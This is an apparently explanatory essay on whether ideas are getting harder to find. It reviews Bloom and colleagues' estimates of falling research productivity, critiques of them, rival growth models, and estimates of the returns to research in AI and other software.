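The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold fall when they counted only research on semiconductors, a 26-fold fall under a broader definition, and a 347-fold fall for Intel alone. When they instead used the productivity of the semiconductor industry between 1975 and 2011 as the outcome, they found falls of between 5-fold and 13-fold. In all of these estimates, the same growth takes several times as much research as it used to.

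### Crops

For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues measured the outcome of research as the growth rate of yield per acre between 1969 and 2009. They preferred this to yield per farmer, which depends heavily on tractors and other machinery. They counted public and private research on each crop in two ways, first including only work on better seeds and then adding work on crop protection, such as pesticides.

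Research on corn seed grew 23-fold, while its productivity fell 52-fold. Productivity fell by more than research grew because the percentage growth rate of yields was also lower at the end of the period than at the beginning. For cotton, yield growth sped up and research that includes crop protection grew only 1.7-fold, so research productivity rose by 1.3% a year. Cotton by this measure is the only exception to the decline in research productivity in the paper's summary of its results.

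### Medicine

The number of new drugs approved per effective researcher fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, or about fivefold in total. Scannell, writing for the OECD, describes a much steeper decline, with the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research falling roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Part of the gap comes from his earlier starting date, and part probably comes from adjusting for prices instead of wages. Wages have risen faster than prices, so a fixed real budget pays for fewer researchers over time. The decline ended around 2010 and approvals rose modestly, but each newer drug treats fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

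Counting drugs gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated how many years of life people gained as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. They had no good data on research spending by disease, so they instead counted publications in PubMed, a database of medical research, and, separately, publications on clinical trials.

The measured decline depends heavily on what counts as research. For all cancers together, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 if every publication counts, but 4.8-fold if only clinical trials count. For heart disease, it fell 5.3-fold by the first measure and 25-fold by the second. Productivity in cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, which suggests that a field can become easier for a while before it becomes harder.

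### Companies

Chips, crops and two diseases might not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also used Compustat, a database of companies listed on American stock exchanges. They measured the output of research by the growth of a company's sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over each decade from the 1980s. Among the 469 companies whose sales they could follow for three decades, research effort grew 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Only 12% of those companies became more productive at research, and in about 4% research productivity changed by less than 1% a year.

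This evidence is broader than the case studies but less direct. A company's sales can grow because a rival goes bankrupt, and young companies tend to grow faster than mature ones regardless of their research. Slowing sales growth accounts for a good part of the ninefold fall. Bloom and colleagues also excluded decades in which a company shrank, but the fall was still at least sixfold when they relaxed this rule.

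In the published version, Bloom and colleagues added data from the American census of manufacturing. Research productivity fell there too, by 7.8% a year in the main estimate. When they measured research effort by the number of scientists instead of spending divided by wages, research productivity fell by 6.0% a year, so the wage adjustment alone didn't produce the result.

### The American economy

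Research productivity could fall for every existing product while overall progress stayed steady, if people kept inventing new products, as when electricity replaced steam power and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the United States as a whole. They measured progress using total factor productivity (TFP), which is economic output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. They measured research effort by national spending on "intellectual property products", mostly research and development but also software, books, music and films.

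TFP grew by 1.82% a year in the 1930s and 1.01% a year between 2000 and 2014, a 1.8-fold slowdown. Research effort grew 23-fold, so research productivity fell 41-fold, nearly all of it because of the growth in effort. The working paper gives the yearly decline as 5.1% in one place and 5.3% in another, but at either rate research productivity halves about every 13 years. The country would therefore have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

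### Why β differs so much between fields

The table gives the working paper's estimates. The published figures for cancer differ slightly. The ranges come from different ways of counting research or, for companies, different ways of measuring outcomes.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
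| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9% | 7–11 | 4.5–7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4–7.3% | 9–16 | 3.8–6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.3–6.1% | 11–21 | 3.7–6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | rose by 1.3% | – | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 | – |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 0.6–5.7% | 12–116 | – |
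| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6.1–10.1% | 7–11 | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7–7.2% | 10–19 | – |
| Listed companies | three decades | 4.5–14.5% | 5–15 | 0.9–1.8 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but β is far lower for chips because it measures the fall per unit of progress, not per year. With λ set at 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. That is about 7%/35% = 0.2 for chips and about 5%/1.5%, or more than 3, for the economy.

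Each doubling of the number of transistors multiplied the research effort needed to keep up the same pace of progress by only 2^0.2 = 1.15, while a doubling of TFP multiplies it by 2^3.4 = 10.6. But the number of transistors doubled every two years, while TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double. In those 46 years chip makers would go through 23 doublings, which together would multiply the required effort by about 24. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies were willing to pay for this because demand for better chips, which almost every industry uses, was growing so fast.

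β also depends on the assumption about λ and on the unit of progress. If λ is 0.75, some of the measured fall is due to crowding and β for chips is about 0.15. The choice of unit can matter more. Suppose a chip's usefulness rises with the square root of its number of transistors. Usefulness then grows at half the rate, and the same history gives a β of 0.4. Part of the difference between corn and chips therefore comes from measuring one in bushels per acre and the other in transistors.

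The health rows have no β because their outcomes aren't percentage growth rates.

### Did the authors count the right research?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues published the most detailed critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, in 2021. Their objections concern the data and the definition of an idea.

They argue that most of the research counted for Moore's Law had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip. Semiconductor companies also design camera sensors, power supplies and radio components, many of which gain nothing from greater density. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, all among the largest contributors to the count in 2014, design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them.

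Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could eliminate the 18-fold rise. Excluding research outside semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, as in one of the original paper's own estimates. If the number of other uses for semiconductors also doubled, the rise is 4-fold. If the average researcher is now at the 99.25th percentile of ability instead of the 99.75th, and therefore has a quarter as many ideas, there is no rise. If older and more bureaucratic companies also make research twice as hard, the necessary effort has halved.

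The first two steps are reasonable, and together they would reduce the yearly fall in research productivity from 6.8% to about 3.2%. The last two are much more speculative. It is a lot to assume that a shift of half a percentile would produce a fourfold drop in ideas. The step about bureaucracy gives a reason why progress takes more research effort, so it doesn't show that the effort needed hasn't risen. Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as hypothetical and say that a constant number of researchers is implausible. Bloom and colleagues make much the same point in a reply printed with the critique, asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality were working on Moore's Law in 1975 as in 2005.

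The point about talent still has some merit, because dividing spending by wages adjusts for ability only if pay reflects ability, and it often doesn't. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned about $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average man with a four-year degree earned $20,516. If a company replaced a few engineers like him with many ordinary ones, its research spending could rise sharply without any increase in useful effort. Nobody has good data on how much this happened in semiconductors.

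In medicine, Guzey and colleagues found that Bloom and colleagues measured death rates differently for the two diseases. For cancer they used the risk of death among people who already have it, and for heart disease they used the risk across the whole population. The heart disease measure therefore includes progress in preventing the disease, but the cancer measure doesn't. In a comment in their code, Bloom and colleagues explain that deaths from cancer had risen partly because people no longer died of other things first. That is a sensible reason to treat cancer differently, but using different measures makes the two results hard to compare, and they don't address this in their reply.

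Crop yields are hard to interpret because weeds and pests develop resistance. If a weedkiller stops working after ten years and researchers invent a replacement every ten years, they are as inventive as ever but yields don't rise. Some of the growth in agricultural research may therefore have gone into preventing losses. Excluding research on crop protection doesn't solve this, since resistant weeds can cancel out the gains from better seeds. Raising yields still takes more research than it used to, but that may be because the weeds changed rather than because good ideas became rarer.

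### Is productivity a good measure of innovation?

Guzey and colleagues argue more generally that TFP is a poor measure of technological progress. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. These declines don't mean that either country lost technical knowledge, because TFP also depends on recessions, management and how well an economy allocates its workers. It also largely misses free services such as Wikipedia.

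These are good reasons not to treat a decade of TFP growth as a measure of that decade's inventions, but they don't explain a 41-fold decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues point out that research effort in their data doubles every 10 to 15 years, so true growth would have to double that often too for research productivity to stay constant. A measurement error of the same size every year wouldn't explain the decline. If research productivity had stayed constant, the 23-fold rise in American research effort would have raised growth from 1.82% a year to about 42%.

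The internet suggests how large the error could be. Guzey and colleagues ask readers who earn $200,000 whether they would rather keep their full salary and lose the internet, or keep the internet and earn $100,000. Anyone who chooses the internet values it at at least $100,000 a year, almost none of which appears in economic statistics. Suppose, generously, that the internet doubled everyone's real income in this way over 30 years, and that all the gain counted as productivity. That would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. TFP growth since 2000 would then be about 3.3% instead of 1%, and research productivity since the 1930s would have fallen about 13-fold instead of 41-fold.

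### Why use percentage growth as the standard?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepts that progress has become harder on the paper's definition, but asks why that definition should be the benchmark. Guzey and colleagues give the example of a wheat field that yields 100 bushels an acre, where researchers are raising the yield by 3% a year. Forty years later, the yield is about 270 bushels, and the same number of researchers are raising it by 2% a year. Their productivity has fallen by a third in percentage terms, but they are adding 5.4 bushels a year instead of 3. Guzey and colleagues would say that the ideas have become easier to find.

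For chips, measuring progress in transistors added instead of percentage growth reverses the result. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Per researcher, it was about 64,000 times larger. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because living standards in countries like the United States have risen by a roughly constant percentage each year for more than a century, and they wanted to know what it takes to sustain that growth.

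Critics also accuse Bloom and colleagues of measuring progress inconsistently. They measured medical progress in years because life expectancy has risen by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. Yet they measured crop yields in percentages, even though yields have also risen along a roughly straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if researchers choose whichever unit makes past progress look constant, any growth in research effort will look like falling productivity. They calculate that if each additional year of life counts as a larger achievement than the last, medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006.

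The inconsistency is real, but most of the other results don't depend on percentages. The absolute amount each researcher adds, such as bushels per acre, falls whenever β is above 1. In the table, β is well above 1 for corn, soybeans, wheat and the American economy. If TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the early 2000s, as growth of 1.5% a year implies, then research productivity fell about 14-fold even in absolute terms. Chips are the clear exception, along with cotton when research on crop protection is counted. For companies, β is close to 1.

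Bloom and colleagues reply that if it takes exponentially growing research to raise yields by a constant number of bushels, then raising them by a constant percentage must take even more research. Their main conclusion is therefore stronger where yields rise linearly.

### More expensive ideas

Bloom and colleagues' evidence shows directly that the same percentage growth now takes much more research effort than it did a few decades ago. In an article for managers, which their critics have quoted, they made the broader claim that "unique, original, and untapped ideas are getting more expensive to find", but they didn't count individual ideas or compare their quality. Research can also become more expensive and still be a good investment, because a 1% improvement is worth more in a rich economy than in a poor one.

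A brief on the study from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2017) compares research to drilling for oil. Geologists kept predicting that oil production would peak, but companies kept finding more oil in deep water and shale, at a higher cost. New ideas also keep coming at a higher cost, so growth depends on how much people will spend as well as on how many ideas remain.

We can't tell from the figures alone why research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may have shifted their research from improving products to protecting their market position. If so, measured research productivity would fall even if good ideas were as easy to find as ever.

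## Could falling research productivity have another explanation?

Research productivity can fall in national statistics simply because a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. Several economists built growth models on this idea in the late 1990s, and these are still the main rival to semi-endogenous growth models. Philip Trammell calls them "second-wave" models in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his 2025 paper on them, while other economists call them Schumpeterian.

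### More people, more products

Let M be the number of products and A their average quality. Each product then has E/M researchers, and a simple version of the theory is

dA/dt = θ · (E/M) · A, so that g = θ · E/M

This is Romer's equation with research effort per product, E/M, in place of total effort. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, E/M stays constant and so does the growth rate.

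Suppose a small country's only vehicle is the bicycle, and 100 researchers improve it by 2% a year. Then the population doubles, and so does the number of researchers.

| Theory | What the 200 researchers do | Yearly improvement | Measured research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | All work on bicycles | 4% | Unchanged |
| Semi-endogenous | All work on bicycles, which are now twice as hard to improve | 2% | Halved |
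| Second-wave | 100 work on bicycles and 100 on scooters | 2% | Halved |

National statistics look the same in the last two rows, but the theories differ in what happens when the population stops growing. In semi-endogenous growth theory progress fades, while in second-wave theory bicycles and scooters both keep improving by 2% a year.

People also gain from having a choice of vehicles. How much they gain depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between products, because a scooter adds little if it's almost the same as a bicycle. In the standard models, income is proportional to M^(1/(σ − 1)), where M is the number of products. With σ = 4, doubling the number of products raises income by a one-time 26%. If the population and the number of products both grow by 1% a year, variety adds 0.33 percentage points to annual income growth.

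Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* argues that a bigger market offers more profit to inventors, and new firms enter with products of their own until that profit is gone. A firm might therefore develop the scooter instead of a better bicycle. Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who noticed in the 1930s that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. Gilfillan had found a 1901 book with 20 ways to guide the piston rod of a steam engine, as James Watt's "parallel motion" did.

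In Young's model, when two identical economies open to trade, the number of products available in each doubles, but quality improves no faster than before. A government that refunds a fixed share of every firm's research spending also increases the number of products but not long-run growth. To raise long-run growth, it has to pay more to firms that make larger improvements.

The result holds only if new products don't reduce the cost of introducing later ones. When Young added this spillover to the model, larger economies once again grew faster than smaller ones. The theory also uses Romer's convenient assumption that the exponent on A is exactly 1, though only for improvements to a given product.

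### Products that run out of improvements

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell for almost every product they followed. That is hard to reconcile with the simple version of this theory, in which a constant number of researchers per product is enough for constant growth.

The national figures also fit this explanation poorly. The American population grew about 2.6-fold between 1930 and 2015, while research effort grew 23-fold. If the number of products had grown only as fast as the population, research per product would have risen almost ninefold, and the growth rate should have risen about as much.

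*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the theory that allows for products getting harder to improve. In this version, firms improve a product until they run out of ideas for it, and then new firms replace it with something that still has room for improvement. Camera makers, for example, developed film cameras from simple boxes into single-lens reflex models. When there was little left to improve in film cameras, digital cameras gave engineers sensors and software to work on.

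In the model, each product has a 23% chance per year of losing all potential for further improvement, so it can be improved for a little over four years on average. After that, its quality stays constant while the average quality of products rises by 1.67% a year. It leaves the market once its quality is 13% below average, which would take about eight years for a product that was average when it stopped improving. New products start at 13% below average and then improve. An economist who followed any one product would see research productivity fall to zero, even though the economy kept growing by 2% a year.

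Aghion and colleagues chose these numbers to match American data on business closures, business size and growth, and they describe the exercise as an illustration. If population growth fell from 1% a year to zero, economic growth in their model would slow only from 2% to 1.78%, whereas in semi-endogenous theory it would eventually stop.

This explanation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that new products start close to the current average, since otherwise each generation of firms would have to repeat the progress of the last. There is some evidence for this, as newer American factories have tended to open with higher productivity than older ones did. The second is that inventing a new product always takes the same amount of labour. Aghion and colleagues cite research showing that entry costs rise with productivity, as the model requires, and that American firms employ a roughly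 stable number of research workers each. But neither finding shows directly that the digital camera was as easy to invent as the film camera. If new kinds of product are getting harder to find, growth will still fade.

Firms also don't seem to give up on difficult products as readily as the model suggests. Research on corn seed grew 23-fold while research productivity fell sharply. Genetically modified seed, which arrived in the 1990s, was arguably a new product, so "corn" may be too broad a category to test this. But in that case, research productivity fell despite a fresh start of the kind Aghion and colleagues describe.

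### Why not make fewer products?

Trammell objects that if growth depends on the number of researchers per product, a country could grow much faster by making fewer products.

In the bicycle example, suppose the country gives up scooters and moves all 200 researchers back to improving bicycles. With σ = 4, the loss of variety immediately makes people 21% poorer. But under second-wave theory, bicycles now improve by 4% a year instead of 2%. Compared with keeping both vehicles, people are equally well off after 12 years and more than twice as well off after 50.

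The country could keep halving its range of products, each time doubling its growth rate and suffering another one-time loss. In models where the range can shrink towards zero and researchers can switch products instantly, the country could produce unlimited output in as little time as it liked. Real researchers can't switch instantly, but Trammell argues that shrinking the range would still be extraordinarily worthwhile. No country has done this, although any country could have, and perhaps even a large company or a charity.

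*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to its early modern level would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of consumption. I think this result is more likely to reflect a fault in the models than a missed opportunity.

Young's model avoids the problem because extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. The cost of an improvement rises exponentially with its size, so each doubling of a firm's budget adds the same amount to the improvement. If one doubling adds 10 percentage points, a thousandfold increase (about ten doublings) adds only about 100. In the general equation, this means that λ falls towards zero as more people work on a single product. A country that gave up scooters would then gain much less from its extra bicycle researchers.

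Aghion and colleagues avoid the problem by capping how fast any product can improve. The cap is high enough that firms in the model never reach it, so they can't tell from their business data whether it exists. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls such severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable". It also objects that they almost rule out faster growth in larger economies by assumption, which leaves little for the growing number of products to explain.

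Pietro Peretto's 2018 model removes a different weakness, the need for an exponent of exactly 1. But according to Trammell, this makes the problem of excess variety worse. For most parameter values, growth in Peretto's model would accelerate without limit if the range of products and total research effort stayed fixed.

Trammell guesses that research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas have become harder to find. He is reluctant to dismiss a rival theory that many growth economists accept. But he suspects that their number makes the theory look stronger than it is, because economists who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have mostly moved on to other questions.

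### Do companies still gain as much from research?

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) points out that companies have increased their research spending. One might expect managers to cut it if research productivity were really falling by 8–10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for private companies. The increase alone proves little, since expensive improvements can still be worth buying, so Ando, Bessen and Wang also measured what companies got for their money.

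They linked confidential US Census surveys of research spending to data on the inputs and output of individual factories. This gave them about 670,000 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 2018, including many owned by small firms. They then compared companies within the same narrow industry to see how much more productive a factory was when its owner had spent more on research the year before.

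| Period | Productivity gain from 1% more research | Yearly return on research | Estimated yearly obsolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | 0.010% | 8.8% | 12% |
| 1992–1999 | 0.010% | 5.8% | 8% |
| 2000–2007 | 0.013% | 21.6% | 24% |
| 2008–2018 | 0.019% | 23.5% | 32% |

The return, meaning the extra revenue per year from one more dollar of accumulated research, rose from about 9 cents to about 24 cents, assuming research loses 15% of its value each year. Ando and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only the variation in spending predicted by tax credits, which they did because more productive companies might have more money for research. The pattern also held when they compared each factory with itself over time.

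These results are more compatible with Bloom and colleagues than they seem. On the latest estimate, a company has to increase its research by about 69% each time it wants to become 1% more productive. On the earliest estimate, it had to increase its research by about 170% each time. So steady growth still takes ever more research, but the increases needed are smaller than they used to be.

The study also measures productivity from revenue. If a company's new product brings in $10 million, of which $8 million comes from customers who left a rival, the company gains $10 million but the economy gains much less. Ando and colleagues think such rivalry has grown. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell, so companies should have accepted lower returns rather than demand higher ones. By elimination, they conclude that research must be losing its value faster. They also find that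 companies invest less when their rivals do more research, and that this effect has become stronger. They use this effect to estimate the obsolescence rates in the table. At 12% a year, research loses half its value in about five and a half years, and at 32% in less than two.

This can happen quickly. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979 and soon had more than 18 competitors. In 1983, Lotus released the program that replaced it as market leader.

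Ando and colleagues suggest that returns after obsolescence may therefore have stayed about the same, but the estimates are quite uncertain. If research lost 10% of its value a year in the early period and 30% in the late one, the return before obsolescence rose from 6% to 48%, more than faster obsolescence can explain. The obsolescence rates are also lower bounds with wide margins of error. The study covers only manufacturing, so it doesn't show whether research in software or medicine has followed the same course.

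Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, looked at patents instead of revenue. They tracked the patents of all American firms over 45 years and asked whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still go along with growth. Patents per unit of research have risen. Firms whose patenting grows faster also see faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined.

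Companies could be getting more patents by dividing their ideas more finely, since the amount of invention in a patent can vary. The steady link with productivity makes this less likely to be the full explanation. According to Ando and colleagues, an earlier version of the study also found that "breakthrough" patents had become more responsive to research spending. Still, many valuable ideas never become patents, and the results don't show what has been slowing firms down.

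Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the productivity slowdown, suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell". If so, the number of researchers may not be what limits growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding a vast number of artificial researchers is the right remedy if each researcher is producing smaller gains, but not necessarily if the problem lies elsewhere.

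### Red tape and rent-seeking

Institutions may also have made researchers less productive. Trammell mentions that Patrick Collison, who helped launch the "progress studies" movement, has suggested red tape and changes in culture as causes. He also mentions a 2007 model by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos in which a larger population has more capacity for research but loses the benefit to rent-seeking, which is effort to capture or protect profits rather than create anything new.

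In the knowledge production function, red tape lowers θ, which the other theories treat as constant. Rent-seeking means that part of E isn't research.

Lost time alone can't explain the 41-fold fall in research productivity in the national figures. If scientists now spent half their working hours on grant applications and compliance, productivity would halve. For it to fall 41-fold, a scientist who once did 40 hours of research a week would now have to do about one. Institutions could reduce productivity more by steering scientists towards safe projects, but that effect is much harder to measure. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post from the progress studies community, argues that harder ideas explain part of the slowdown of the last 50 years but not all of it.

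National totals can't separate bad institutions from fishing out, because rules have multiplied over the same decades in which knowledge has accumulated. Economists could compare countries instead. Scientists everywhere draw on much the same published knowledge, so institutions would be the likelier cause if research productivity fell mainly where rules became stricter, and fishing out would be likelier if it fell equally everywhere. Economists could also study new fields, which should be productive if the problem is fishing out, but slow if the problem is institutions and their researchers face the same funding rules and committees as everyone else. It would also help to separate company spending on discovery from spending on patent disputes and other ways of protecting a market position.

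### What if AI did the research?

The explanations have very different implications for automated research. In semi-endogenous models, growth accelerates without limit if AI can do enough of both research and production, even before automation is complete. The section "What happens to the pace of progress when AI does the research?" derives the threshold.

Trammell considers what would happen if second-wave theory were right, and reaches two quite different answers. One assumes severely diminishing returns to research on any one product. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If there is a maximum speed of improvement, adding AI researchers can't raise it. Growth could still accelerate if robots also did all the production, because they would build more robots, and each generation would be more efficient at doing so. Suppose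 the number of robots initially grows by 10% a year and their efficiency by 2%. The growth rate of the number of robots then doubles every 35 years, reaching 20% after 35 years and 40% after 70. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but much slower than the runaway growth in semi-endogenous models.

The other answer assumes that the economy has wasted most of its research on unnecessary variety. AI researchers could then speed up growth enormously just by coordinating on a small number of products, even if they had no robots and were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. Trammell finds this much less plausible, for the same reason he doubts the models behind it.

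Automating research but not production has less certain effects. Trammell and Korinek find that it may speed up growth if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, but that growth could stay bounded if something else constrains research.

If research productivity is falling for the reasons suggested by the evidence from companies, AI could produce many more inventions but raise growth less than expected, because companies would replace one another's products faster or struggle to turn their patents into sales. Under the institutional explanation, AI's effect depends on which rules are slowing research. An AI system doesn't have to write grant applications, but a drug it designs still has to go through clinical trials.

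## How are the returns to research measured, and what are they for AI?

On Bloom and colleagues' figures, with λ set at 1, returns to research (r) are about 0.3 for the American economy and about 5 for the number of transistors on a chip. Because r varies this much, forecasters can't use an estimate from another field and have to estimate it for AI software. They care most about whether r is above or below 1, and the estimates for AI fall on both sides. In the simplest model of fully automated AI research, if outside inputs don't grow, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1, for reasons given in the section "What happens to the pace of progress when AI does the research?"

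### Dividing one growth rate by another

When technology grows steadily, r is the growth rate of technology, g, divided by the growth rate of research effort, n. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so that a given result needs only a third as much computing power, or compute, as it did the year before. If research effort also triples every year, r is 1. If effort only doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Growth this fast has to be compared in logarithms, so dividing 200% by 100% would give the wrong answer.

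This shortcut works only if the growth rate of technology is roughly constant. Otherwise g changes at the proportional rate λ · n − β · g. Calling that rate c and rearranging gives

g/n = r − c / (β · n)

The ratio of growth rates is higher than the true r if progress was slowing during the period (c is negative), and lower if progress was speeding up. The error is larger when β is small.

Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for AI so far, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. They don't expect the assumption to hold if AI systems start speeding up their own development.

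### Why λ and β are hard to separate

Data from a period of steady growth can be used to estimate r, but not λ and β separately. If effort and technology both double every two years, λ = β = 0.5 and λ = β = 2 fit the data equally well. But a sudden doubling of effort would raise the rate of discovery 1.4-fold if both exponents are 0.5, and fourfold if both are 2.

To estimate λ and β separately, economists need data in which research effort changes abruptly. If effort jumps while the stock of knowledge has barely changed, the immediate rise in the rate of discovery shows λ. The speed at which growth then falls back shows β. In most fields such jumps are rare, and effort and technology rise together.

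Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that N observations are worth only about N · (1 − ρ²) for estimating the two exponents separately, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of effort and technology. Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States cover the 67 years from 1948 to 2014 and have a correlation of 0.974, so they are worth 67 × 0.051, or about three observations, for this purpose. The data are still quite informative about r.

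### Four methods

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate r. The crudest divides the growth rates, and the other three fit the knowledge production function to data.

Linear regression starts from the logarithm of the equation for the growth rate:

log g = log θ + λ · log E − β · log A

This relationship is linear, so ordinary statistical software can estimate λ and β from yearly figures for g, E and A. But the method fails if technology stops improving or declines, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the method can't be used on that data.

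Maximum likelihood estimation avoids this problem by adding luck to the equation. Effort determines the expected progress in each period, and chance makes the actual progress higher or lower. The method then finds the values of λ, β and the other parameters that make the observed history most probable. To measure how uncertain these estimates are, Erdil and colleagues repeat the fit 100 times on randomly varied versions of the data, a technique called bootstrapping. The results depend substantially on the kind of luck they assume. They assume many small ups and downs for American productivity, and also allow occasional large jumps for chess software.

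Both of these methods need detailed data. The equation has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), so determining them takes growth figures for at least three periods, and more once luck is included. For many kinds of software, the only published figure is an average growth rate over a decade or two. In those cases, Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which starts from a deliberately wide range of values for each parameter and gives more weight to the combinations that predict the observed growth rate well. Before they include any data, their median for r is 1, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5.

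### American productivity

For the United States, the methods give similar values of r. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.1, which makes r 0.32 if λ is 1. Dividing productivity growth of 1.41% a year by effort growth of 5.15% gives 0.27. Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.25 by maximum likelihood.

The estimates of the separate exponents are less precise than the estimate of r. The best fit is λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. In six of the 100 repetitions, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six, r has a standard error of only 0.056.

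Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research effort affected productivity, and couldn't rule out that it had no effect (λ = 0). If it had none, chance would produce evidence this strong about 13% of the time. They conclude that the data barely support the assumption that more research raised American productivity, which they say strengthens Guzey and colleagues' criticism that Bloom and colleagues counted the wrong research.

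That conclusion is a fair warning about the data, but it gives little reason to think research has no effect. With the equivalent of three observations, the test would probably have missed an effect even if λ were 1. Most economists believe that more researchers make more discoveries, but they have to base that belief on something other than these figures.

### Chess

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers have published how much its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rises when it gets more time to compute. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to convert 255 rating measurements into algorithmic efficiency, counting a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day on proposed changes.

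Their estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so values from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 are plausible. Because effort and efficiency were less closely correlated than in the American economy, they could also estimate the two exponents separately, with λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48.

Dividing the growth rates would have given a misleading estimate of r here. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the better estimate of 0.83. With r at 0.83, 23% annual growth in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster, so the fitted equation implies that its progress had to slow. A large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, also raised the average growth in efficiency.

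The evidence that effort matters is stronger for chess than for the American economy. If tests had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data and checked it against the rest. The version that included effort made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version without it did, a modest advantage.

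The tests may not have caused the progress, though, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. The number of tests also measures experiments rather than people, so the estimate doesn't directly show what would happen if more programmers worked on Stockfish with the same number of computers.

### Other software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, so they used the Bayesian method. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field, according to OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

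| Field | What became more efficient | Time to double | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Compute for training | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of experience needed to learn | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running time | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
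| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running time | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A SAT solver checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

Computer vision improved more than twice as fast as SAT solvers, but its r is much lower because its workforce grew much faster. The ratios in the last column imply that the number of authors grew by about 90% a year in computer vision and only about 9% a year in SAT solving. The estimated rate of progress for SAT solvers is very rough. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law with a statement in another study's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

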